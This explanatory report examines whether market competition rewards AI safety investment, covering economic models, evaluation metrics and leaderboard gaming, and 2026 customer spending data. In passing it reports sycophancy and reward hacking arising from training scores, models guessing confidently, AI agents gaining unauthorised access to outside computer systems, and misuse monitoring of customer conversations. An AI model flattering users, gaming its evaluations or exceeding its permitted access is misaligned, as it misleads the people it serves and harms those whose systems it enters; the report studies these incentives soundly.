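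*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, describes a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines and reputational damage for these failures. The provider bears none of this directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

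A firm's cost of producing one unit is

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data. No amount of data can lower costs below a. The second term is the extra cost of imperfect safety training, with b setting its size and β how quickly more data reduces it. If b is $8 and β is 0.5, then 100 examples leave an extra cost of $0.80 per unit, and it takes 400 to halve that. General examples collected by the provider count for less than a firm's own. Under one setting of the model, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth about as much as 100 collected by a travel agency from its own customers.

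The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms add their own safety training and finally decide how much to produce.

Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that reduces its failures lowers its costs and takes sales from its competitors. It counts those sales as a gain, although they only move from one firm to another. With four firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each firm values a cost reduction twice as much as the industry does. If β is 1 and the provider has done little training itself, the firms' amount of effective safety data is 41% higher than would maximise industry profit.

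This supports the race to the top, with qualifications. Maximum industry profit is a low standard because it leaves out what consumers gain from lower costs. When those gains are included, the same four firms invest too little. Adding competitors can also reduce safety, because each firm then sells less and gains less from lower costs. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to four lowers their effective safety data by about 13%.

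The provider may invest too little in safety even to maximise industry profit, because it pays for the work before it bargains over fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit. If bargaining splits the benefit evenly, under subscription pricing the provider may collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The firms would pay it more as a group, but each negotiates separately.

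Changing who pays for accidents doesn't necessarily solve this. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety stays the same. Adding new liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can prevent little of it, new liability may mainly make AI less profitable and discourage investment.

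Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. The main model also has a single provider, so it can't show what happens when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete. An appendix sketches a version with several providers, in which investment stays the same and fees fall, but it assumes that switching is costly for customers and that there is no reward for arriving first.

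### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who suffers when a system fails, whether safety work slows a developer down, and whether rivals can respond to each other.

| Model | Who bears the harm | Does safety slow development or release? | Can rivals respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | Yes | No, they choose once |
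| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm | Yes | Only if one commits first |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms, through lost profits | Yes | Yes, at once or after a delay |
| Choi and colleagues | Society, with the firm paying part | Yes, by one period | Only in the second period |
| Gan | Every lab | Yes | No, each sets one constant share |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | The firms that buy the model | No, it costs only money | Buyers respond to the provider |

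In Tsoy's model, the harm falls on the buyers themselves, while in the race models a catastrophe also hurts people outside the developer that causes it. Both kinds of model can therefore apply to the same company. A developer might spend heavily to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, because its customers complain, while racing towards a system that could cause a catastrophe.

How much safety slows a developer down may matter even more. In the example of teams A and B, each point of safety takes away a full point of progress, so A can keep a safety level of only 0.1 and still win. If a point of safety took away a fifth as much progress, A could keep a level of 0.5 and still win. If it took away a tenth as much, A could be completely safe. Dario Amodei's claim that safety and the best model don't conflict implies that this slowdown is close to zero. That may be true of training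 a model to follow instructions, which customers want anyway, but it is much less plausible for a developer that holds back a finished model for three months of testing.

Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful, and that developers have already found the best balance between safety and usefulness. His analysis also includes no advantage to being first, so delay doesn't hurt developers. Adding a race between providers could therefore weaken the incentive to invest in safety.

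The models' results also seem to conflict on transparency, since knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and safer in Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first model, a team chooses only once, so it can use news of a close rival to decide how much safety to give up. In the second, firms can change speed later, and both have a reason to hold back because each knows the other can speed up in response. For AI developers, transparency is therefore more likely to help if it comes early, while rivals still have time to respond.

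## The view that the choice of metric decides the direction

On the third view, competition pushes developers towards whatever customers, investors and evaluators score, so it can raise or lower safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, teams cut safety because that helps them win. If the prize went instead to the safest system above some minimum capability, the same teams would compete on safety.

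*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this for leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI models. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is the weighted share of comparisons it wins against rivals, minus its costs. Suppose two developers are level on everything, and a leaderboard gives 90% of the weight to how helpful an answer seems and 10% to its accuracy. A small gain in apparent helpfulness then raises a developer's win rate nine times as much as an equal gain in accuracy. If the evaluator swaps the weights, the gain in accuracy raises the win rate nine times as much as the gain in apparent helpfulness. The swap reverses the incentive gradient, the direction in which a small change to a product improves the score its maker is rewarded for.

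Raman and colleagues also studied ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. Each extra 10 points behind the best rival was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Both patterns are what one would expect if developers chase scores, but Raman and colleagues say they haven't shown that evaluation caused them. Customers may have wanted the same improvements. None of the eight categories they studied was safety, so the data can't show whether developers would chase a safety score as eagerly.

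### When only part of the job is measurable

The theory behind this view predates AI leaderboards. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some parts of their job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited time, so a bonus for scores draws effort away from things the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and good writing.

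If one ignores risk and measurement error, their formula for the best reward on the measurable task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measurable task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the other task, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much of the other task each extra measurable hour displaces. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth $10 to pupils and displaces half an hour of other teaching, which is worth $16 an hour. The best bonus is $2. If the other teaching were worth $20 an hour, the best bonus would be nothing.

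A fixed wage can therefore be best even when the employer can measure part of the work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. If the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed takes all the attention away from care. The result assumes that people do some work without a bonus, as most salaried employees do.

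A developer judged on usage is in a similar position to the teacher. The developer sees usage figures every day, while a user may learn months later, or never, that a chatbot's medical advice was wrong. Strong rewards for usage will therefore draw engineers and computing power away from accuracy. The fixed wage isn't available as a remedy, because no one sets the income of a company in a competitive market.

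Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that managers give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI developer could do this by paying its safety researchers salaries that don't depend on product growth. Outsiders could more easily judge such arrangements if companies disclosed how they assess their staff. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that social media platforms publish the metrics they use to evaluate the teams that design their feeds.

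The conclusion reverses when one task makes the other easier. If each hour of test preparation freed a quarter of an hour for other teaching, the best bonus in the first example would rise from $2 to $14. Dario Amodei claims there are such "synergies" between safety research and what businesses want to buy. Where he is right, rewarding sales also encourages work on safety.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask result to the AI model itself, with the training score in place of the teacher's bonus. They assume that a model's behaviour reflects partly the score and partly what the developer wanted. Suppose the two count equally, and the score gives pleasing the user twice the intended weight and accuracy half. In the model's behaviour, pleasing the user then gets 1.5 times the intended weight, accuracy 0.75 times, and anything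 the score leaves out 0.5 times. The predicted result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users complained of this in ChatGPT in April 2025.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as models use more tools, because tools can interact. Five tools make 10 pairs and 20 tools make 190, so the possible failures soon outnumber the checks. But they count kinds of failure without considering how much each one matters. A developer that checked only the worst interactions could do much better than one would expect from the count.

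### How much weight correctness needs

Suppose a developer scores two answers by a weighted average of user approval and correctness. Answer X has approval of 0.80 and correctness of 0.60, while answer Y has approval of 0.65 and correctness of 0.85. If correctness has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, X scores 0.80 − 0.20w and Y scores 0.65 + 0.20w, so Y scores higher when w exceeds 0.375. The developer would train its model to answer like X if w were 0.3, and like Y if w were 0.5.

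If the people checking correctness can judge only half the claims and toss a coin for the rest, X's measured correctness will average 0.55 and Y's 0.675. The difference between them halves from 0.25 to 0.125, and Y wins only if w exceeds about 0.55. If the checkers could judge only a quarter of the claims, w would have to exceed about 0.71, and if they could judge none, Y could not win at any weight.

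Better measurement and heavier weighting are therefore partial substitutes. A developer that can't improve its checks can give more weight to the ones it has, as long as they detect some of the real difference in safety.

Heavier weighting works here because the coin tosses average out over many claims. With only a few claims, luck can decide which answer looks more correct, and a heavy weight magnifies its effect. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies this problem for systems that recommend online content. It finds that the weight that serves users best is proportional to how well a signal tracks what they value, divided by the variance of the signal's random error. If likes track value twice as well as clicks but have four times the error variance, a like should get half the weight of a click. So a measure needs more weight if it consistently understates real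 differences, but less if it is erratic.

Facebook's emoji reactions show the damage a badly chosen weight can do. When Facebook introduced them, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its internal evidence later showed that the heavy weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxic content. Milli, Pierson and Garg re-ranked links shared on Facebook in 2017, using weights that allowed for both value and error. The top links contained less misinformation and came from better websites than under Facebook's weights. This was a simulation, and it took the "love" reaction as the standard of what users value, which is debatable.

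*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to the choice of weights for the items in an AI benchmark. The designer compares the social value of the improvements that the weights would bring about with the effort the lab would have to make and the risk that this effort won't succeed. On this approach, an important test item deserves little weight if labs can do almost nothing to improve on it.

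### What common metrics reward

Several metrics already steer AI products, and some capture much more of safety than others.

| Metric | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Answers that please at once | Errors the user can't detect |
| Return visits | Usefulness, but also habit and dependence | Whether users are better off |
| Head-to-head votes | Looking better than a rival's answer | False claims that voters don't check |
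| Task completion | Finishing the job | Damage done along the way |
| Verified error rates | Fewer failures on stated tasks | Failures on tasks nobody tested |
| Incident rates | Fewer harmful events in real use | Unreported harm, and disasters too rare to count |

One clear advantage of head-to-head votes over ratings is that a famous brand can't sway them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena (LM Arena's earlier name). A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the more helpful one. But voters don't have to check whether the answer they pick is true.

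Return visits are an engagement metric, meaning they measure how much or how often people use a product, and they come closest to what a developer earns money from. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes attracting and retaining users as the primary objective of companies that serve AI answers, and proposes retention as one measure of their systems. But people return as readily to a tool they depend on as to one that helps them. A student who does every exercise with a chatbot's help and then fails the exam counts as a success by ratings, return visits and task completion. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators should track what happens to users over time, including how well they later perform without the AI.

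Even an error rate depends on how the evaluator counts. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" would score better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading is a reason AI models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

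Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, want evaluators to change how they score the leading benchmarks. They think adding separate tests for false statements won't be enough while the dominant leaderboards still reward guessing. Their proposal would put the third view into practice, since developers would still compete, but on a different measure.

Incident rates are the broadest of the six metrics, because they can include harm to outsiders and failures that no tester thought of. They are also the slowest, because someone has to be harmed before the harm can be counted.

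### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

On social media, researchers can test what happens when the metric changes but the users stay the same. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order, saying among other things what emotions each post expressed and whether they wanted to see more like it.

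Compared with the most recent posts, the posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much posts usually differ). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Participants valued the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but valued the political posts it chose less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company rewarded for time spent would keep it.

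The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten. However, partisanship fell almost entirely because the simulated feed dropped posts by the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply, and the feed did not push readers further towards their own side.

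Nobody used the simulated feed, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept coming back to it. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study measured their reactions at only one point in time. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking had no significant effect on users' political hostility over up to three months.

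Later work suggests that the conflict with engagement is real but may be manageable. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Northwestern University (2026) reports on a two-month test of a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much.

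### The objection that every metric gets gamed

The obvious objection to the third view is Goodhart's law. Some developers already exploit weaknesses in leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that outsiders can also manipulate vote-based rankings cheaply.

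Developers can also try to change the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that push benchmarks towards what they already do well, and push harder when more depends on the score. This complicates the third view, because making a safety score matter more also gives companies more reason to distort it.

Benchmark scores can diverge from user satisfaction even when providers have no bad intentions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates providers that divide their budgets between research, safety and product. In its simulation, the two diverge when a benchmark's weights differ from what users need and providers learn that working on the benchmark raises scores faster.

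The best reply is that some metrics are much harder to game than others. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train its model on to reach first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranked by average score, and on 22 if it ranked by mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.

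An example with invented numbers shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose an ordinary model averages 40% and the best model 65%. Perfect marks on 11 of the 24 tasks would give the ordinary model the higher average score. But if the ordinary model beats 50% of its rivals on each task and the best model beats 97%, the ordinary model would need to come first on 23 tasks to have the higher win rate. Training on more tasks costs more and is easier to detect, but a rich developer might still pay for it, and it is only one kind of gaming.

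In Milli, Pierson and Garg's model, gaming a metric doesn't mislead users when two producers can do it equally easily. Both waste resources, but their efforts cancel out, and the better product ranks first as often as it would without gaming. By this reasoning, Chatbot Arena's private testing was harmful partly because only some developers had much access to it.

Gaming is also less of a problem when the easiest way to raise a score is to improve the product. A developer can raise its ratings by having its chatbot compliment people, but to lower the chatbot's error rate on new tasks that an outsider keeps secret, it mostly has to make the chatbot more accurate.

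### Where the three views part

On all three views, a developer will fix failures that drive its customers away. The views differ most on what customers will do when a safer system is more expensive or comes out later. On the first view, many will still choose the safer system, while on the second they will take the cheaper or newer one. On the third, their choice depends on whether they can see a safety metric they trust when they buy.

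The views also differ over what users reward. If people prefer flattering answers to accurate ones even when they can tell them apart, competition for consumers works against safety, as the second view predicts. But if they prefer flattery only because they can't spot the errors, better information could make the same competition favor safety.

The third view holds only if someone can measure safety well enough that improving it is easier than gaming the metric. Buyers, regulators or investors must also act on the results, or developers' incentives won't change. It is unclear who will hold developers responsible for losses that fall on outsiders rather than customers. Proponents of the first view can point to pressure from employees and concern for reputation, but proponents of the second doubt that either is strong enough when a rival is about to release a better model.

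## Whether customers pay for safety

Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety among the large AI developers, so its sales offer some evidence of whether customers pay for safety. That evidence is imperfect, because a customer who picks Claude may simply want better code, and a reputation isn't a measured failure rate. But customers had plenty of reasons to reconsider their choice in 2026, when prices moved a lot, Anthropic put unusual safeguards on its best model, and agents built by both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems.

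### Where businesses spent their money

OpenRouter, a startup that gives developers access to many companies' models, analysed spending by about 120,000 companies that use Anthropic and OpenAI. At the start of 2026, Anthropic received about three-quarters of what these customers spent on the two. By September the split was roughly even, according to *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

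Data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, seem at first to contradict this. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) describes an index that counts how many of more than 70,000 American businesses pay each developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this count in April. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that by October, 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

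Both can be right, because Ramp counts every paying customer equally. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that a business counts as an adopter if it pays anything during the month, yet Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue from businesses. Suppose 100 companies spend $100,000 in total, one of them spends $80,000 of it, and each gives Anthropic three-quarters of its budget. If the biggest spender then moves $25,000 from Anthropic to OpenAI, Anthropic's share of spending falls from 75% to 50%, although all 100 companies still pay it. Ramp's own spending figures are closer to OpenRouter's. In mid-September, Ramp's customers briefly spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic, for the first time since December.

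Anthropic lost market share, but its sales still grew because the market became much bigger. Its revenue rose nearly sevenfold between the start of the year and July, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times.

Price is the reason customers give most readily for switching AI developers. David Zhu, who runs the sales-software startup Reevo, told the Journal that his company was shifting to OpenAI to save money and depend less on any one developer. David Hsu, who heads the software company Retool, estimated that OpenAI's models cost him about 20% less. In June, OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 series, three models of different sizes and prices, and it soon cut the price of one by 80%.

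Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text. The average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that tokens were starting to sell more like a commodity. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to charge extra for safety, because buyers of a commodity see little difference between suppliers' products.

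Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June tested how much extra businesses would pay for the best model. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that a month later Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested in Anthropic, offered an explanation: "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier." The extra money mainly bought capability, so this was not a direct test of demand for safety. But customers can see capability in their own work, and if few will pay double for it, it seems unlikely that many would pay double for protection against accidents they may never see.

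Anthropic also ran short of computing power. Demand for its coding tool was so strong in the spring that the service often went down, and users complained about the outages and declining quality. Unreliable service, which customers notice at once, may therefore explain some of the business it lost.

Both samples lean towards technology companies. OpenRouter's is largely startups built around AI, and its customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. Ramp's leans towards fast-growing companies and leaves out spending by individual developers. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Companies like these probably watch prices more closely than hospitals do. Retool, for example, makes more money when models get cheaper, Hsu said. Banks and health-care companies, which a Salesforce manager said prefer Anthropic for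 its security, may hardly appear in either sample.

### A safeguard that customers resisted

Some users objected to Fable 5's guardrails, the limits on what it would do. A bigger problem for businesses was Anthropic's rule of keeping their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that an attacker can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each conversation separately and then deletes it can miss the pattern.

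Retool had promised in nearly all its contracts to delete customers' data. Hsu said the company never adopted Fable 5 because it could not have guaranteed that promise while using the model. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, privacy rules kept banks, health-care providers and law firms from adopting the model, and Microsoft restricted its use inside the company.

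Anthropic eventually listed the rule as a business risk, particularly if other developers offered to keep no data. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced such an offer in August. Within a month, Anthropic announced a replacement designed with more than 100 customers. Customers would still have to keep 30 days of data, but could store it on servers they controlled. Automated systems would check the data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. If the systems found something, the customer would investigate. Anthropic would also get an alert, but its staff could not read the conversations.

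This episode shows unusually clearly how customers react to a safeguard that mostly protects other people, in this case the potential victims of attacks carried out with Fable 5. A customer also benefits if the checks reveal that a thief is using its account. Anthropic says its customers generally understood the value of keeping the data. Many of them still would not accept the practice, and a rival was ready to serve them without it.

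Still, customer pressure led Anthropic to replace the monitoring with a version less burdensome to customers rather than drop it, which is roughly what a believer in the race to the top would hope for. The new version may protect outsiders less well, though, because if the customer is the attacker, Anthropic will learn that something set off an alert but won't be able to investigate. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no stored data until the replacement was ready, so neither safeguard covered them in the meantime. An early version of the replacement reached customers only in November.

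It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the data rule. Anthropic changed both the price and the rule when it launched Fable 5.1, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Later sales therefore don't isolate the effect of either change. Analysts and investors mostly blamed Fable 5's slow start on its price. Anthropic had also disabled Fable 5 for all customers in June after the American government restricted its export, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It relaunched the model on July 1.

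### Sales after the July incidents

In mid-July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the evaluation group METR reported in August. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If failures like these drive customers away, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost some from August onwards.

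Ramp's monthly counts don't show a loss. Its June figures, from *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), predate the incidents and serve as a baseline.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic's growth slowed in August and September but picked up again in October. OpenAI gained more in September than in the previous three months combined.

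This count is a poor way to detect a penalty, however, because a company that halves its spending is still a customer. Revenue would reflect the cut. Anthropic told shareholders that its July revenue was $65 billion at an annual rate, up 38% from $47 billion in May. Its revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. If July brought in $5.4 billion (a twelfth of $65 billion), August and September must have averaged about $5.7 billion each, only 5% more than July. The July figure came from unnamed sources and the calculation is rough, but it suggests that growth slowed sharply just after the incidents became public.

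The data rule's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced price cuts in the weeks before Ramp's September report, engineers took their summer holidays, and OpenAI's cheaper models were winning over customers like Retool. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on the data rule and partly on disappointment with several of Anthropic's other models. In late September, Anthropic began releasing its Claude 5.5 models, which it promoted as cheaper and more efficient, and these could have hidden any lasting damage in October.

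Businesses' token purchases are some evidence against a large penalty. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, total spending on tokens hardly grew in August and September, but the number of tokens that businesses bought kept rising. Customers who had become afraid of AI agents would presumably have used them less. Falling prices would explain why spending hardly grew.

That is little evidence of whether customers moved from one developer to another because of the incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs within three weeks of each other, so neither can serve as a comparison without an incident. The share of Ramp's businesses using SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, grew from 4% in July to 6.3% in October, but Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular agent. An incident might also hurt every developer at once. Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus, according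 to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and a comparison between developers would miss a shared loss.

Any penalty was therefore too small to distinguish from the effects of price cuts and new models. A penalty that small gives developers only a weak reason to spend more on preventing the next incident.

### Claude's rise in the App Store

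Consumers rewarded Anthropic more visibly. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days Claude topped the download charts in Apple's App Store, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Most of the people these uses would endanger are not Claude's customers, so the public seems, unusually, to have favoured a company for protecting outsiders.

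But downloading an app is free, and some people may have done it out of curiosity after seeing Claude in the news, or to annoy the government. The new users also didn't seem to be following Anthropic's safety policies closely, since Claude climbed the charts the week after Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. A quarrel with the Pentagon is easier to follow than an amendment to a safety policy, so developers may earn more from public refusals than from careful testing.

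It is unclear how long the rise lasted. Download charts reflect new interest but don't show whether people keep using an app or start paying for it. In June, Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. This is one analyst's judgement, but it suggests that the Pentagon episode did not win Claude a large and lasting following.

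### What corporate buyers say

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, surveyed the heads of information technology at some of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. TechRadar's *'The prize is enormous. The dynamics are shifting.'* reports that 78% used OpenAI's models in production and that the choice of model depended mainly on the task. Respondents preferred OpenAI for general chat and customer support, and Anthropic for software development and data analysis. Some listed higher trust, along with quicker results, as an advantage of models that reason better. Most companies judged their AI spending by productivity and cost savings.

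An investor in AI benefits when demand looks strong, so the respondents' optimistic forecasts of their returns deserve some suspicion, but such an investor has less obvious reason to hide demand for safety. The respondents are also much larger than most of Ramp's customers, and they too chose mainly by performance, which suggests that this preference isn't limited to smaller companies.

The survey also found that 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A company with three suppliers can move its riskiest work to whichever one it considers safest, without signing a new contract. So if safety rarely decides where the work goes, the difficulty of switching does little to explain why. Buyers may not care enough about safety, or they may have no trustworthy way to tell which model is safer.

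### What people will pay for a label

Experiments can separate these two explanations by giving buyers information that the market does not. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the personalised basket, they had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller who would then charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same possible loss from an ordinary surcharge instead of a leak.

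When participants knew the chance of a leak or a surcharge, about half used the AI, whichever risk they faced. When the chance was vague, 56% of those risking a surcharge used it, compared with only 42% of those sharing their preferences and 34% of those sharing their age, gender and income. A developer that won't say how often its system fails may therefore lose customers it could have kept by giving an honest figure.

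Participants then bid for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the label was worth to them. Someone who cared only about money and knew that the risk was 30% should have bid 9 coins, the expected loss. Nobody should have bid more than 15, because at that price the standard basket was just as good. Those who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and the rest bid 13.6.

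The bids of 15 coins may show that people will pay more for certainty than it is worth, but 15 was also the middle of the permitted range, and people who were unsure what to bid might well have chosen it. The surcharge group bid about as much, so the bids mostly reflect a dislike of possible losses rather than a special concern for privacy. That concern showed more clearly afterwards, when people who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins and people who had merely paid the surcharge did not. Bad experiences may therefore make people more willing to pay for safety.

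Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, asked more than 1,400 people which they would buy from sets of imaginary devices, such as internet-connected cameras, that differed in price, features and how long the manufacturer promised to supply security updates. They used these choices to estimate how much each factor mattered. For a product that people considered risky, the update promise accounted for 31% of the influence on their choices, at least twice as much as any other factor. For a product they considered less risky, it accounted for 20%.

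Nobody in the study spent any money, and the percentages depend on the options offered. If every product costs about the same, price will seem not to matter. Evidence from real purchases is more mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers would not pay even a small premium for privacy, while Morgner and colleagues cite research suggesting that people will pay one if the information is prominent and easy to understand. That difference favours the third view, that a trusted and visible metric can change what customers choose. However, the label in the coin experiment was perfectly accurate, unlike any real certificate.

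### Paying for other people's safety

In all this evidence, buyers have been most willing to pay for their own protection. They want code that works, a service that stays up and data that stays private. The coin experiment offered participants protection only for themselves. Security updates also protect others, because attackers can take over household devices and use them against the wider internet, as they did in 2016 with a network called Mirai. But buyers valued a promise of updates less when they saw less risk in the product.

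A developer can therefore expect customers to pay for reliability, up to a point. The 2026 evidence on whether they will pay for measures that mainly protect outsiders consists of some free downloads and a data rule that customers resisted. This evidence is thin, partly because hardly anyone has offered customers such protection as a separately priced product.

A website that sells access to many models could run the missing experiment by showing a randomly chosen half of its customers an independently verified failure rate for each model. The other half would see only the usual information. With 60,000 companies in each half, even a difference of one percentage point in the share choosing a given model would be unlikely to arise by chance. In a second trial, the site could show how often each model helps with attacks on other people. It could also offer discounts at random to estimate how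 much each kind of information is worth to customers. If showing the information attracted as many customers as a 5% discount did, it would be worth about 5% of the price to them.

Measuring the cost of incidents would require weekly spending data for each customer from before and after an accident at one developer, during a period when neither that developer nor its rivals changed prices or released a new model. Developers already have the spending records and could ask departing customers why they left, but such a period may be harder to find.

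## Whether users choose the more flattering model

A company that buys a coding model can check whether the code runs, but someone who asks a chatbot whether she treated her sister fairly has no similar way to check the answer, and she may prefer one that takes her side. If most people do, competition for consumers rewards sycophancy. Yet *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Experiments on what people prefer after talking to a chatbot have given conflicting results.

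### Advice on personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often AI models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had found the poster at fault. On average, the 11 models tested said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

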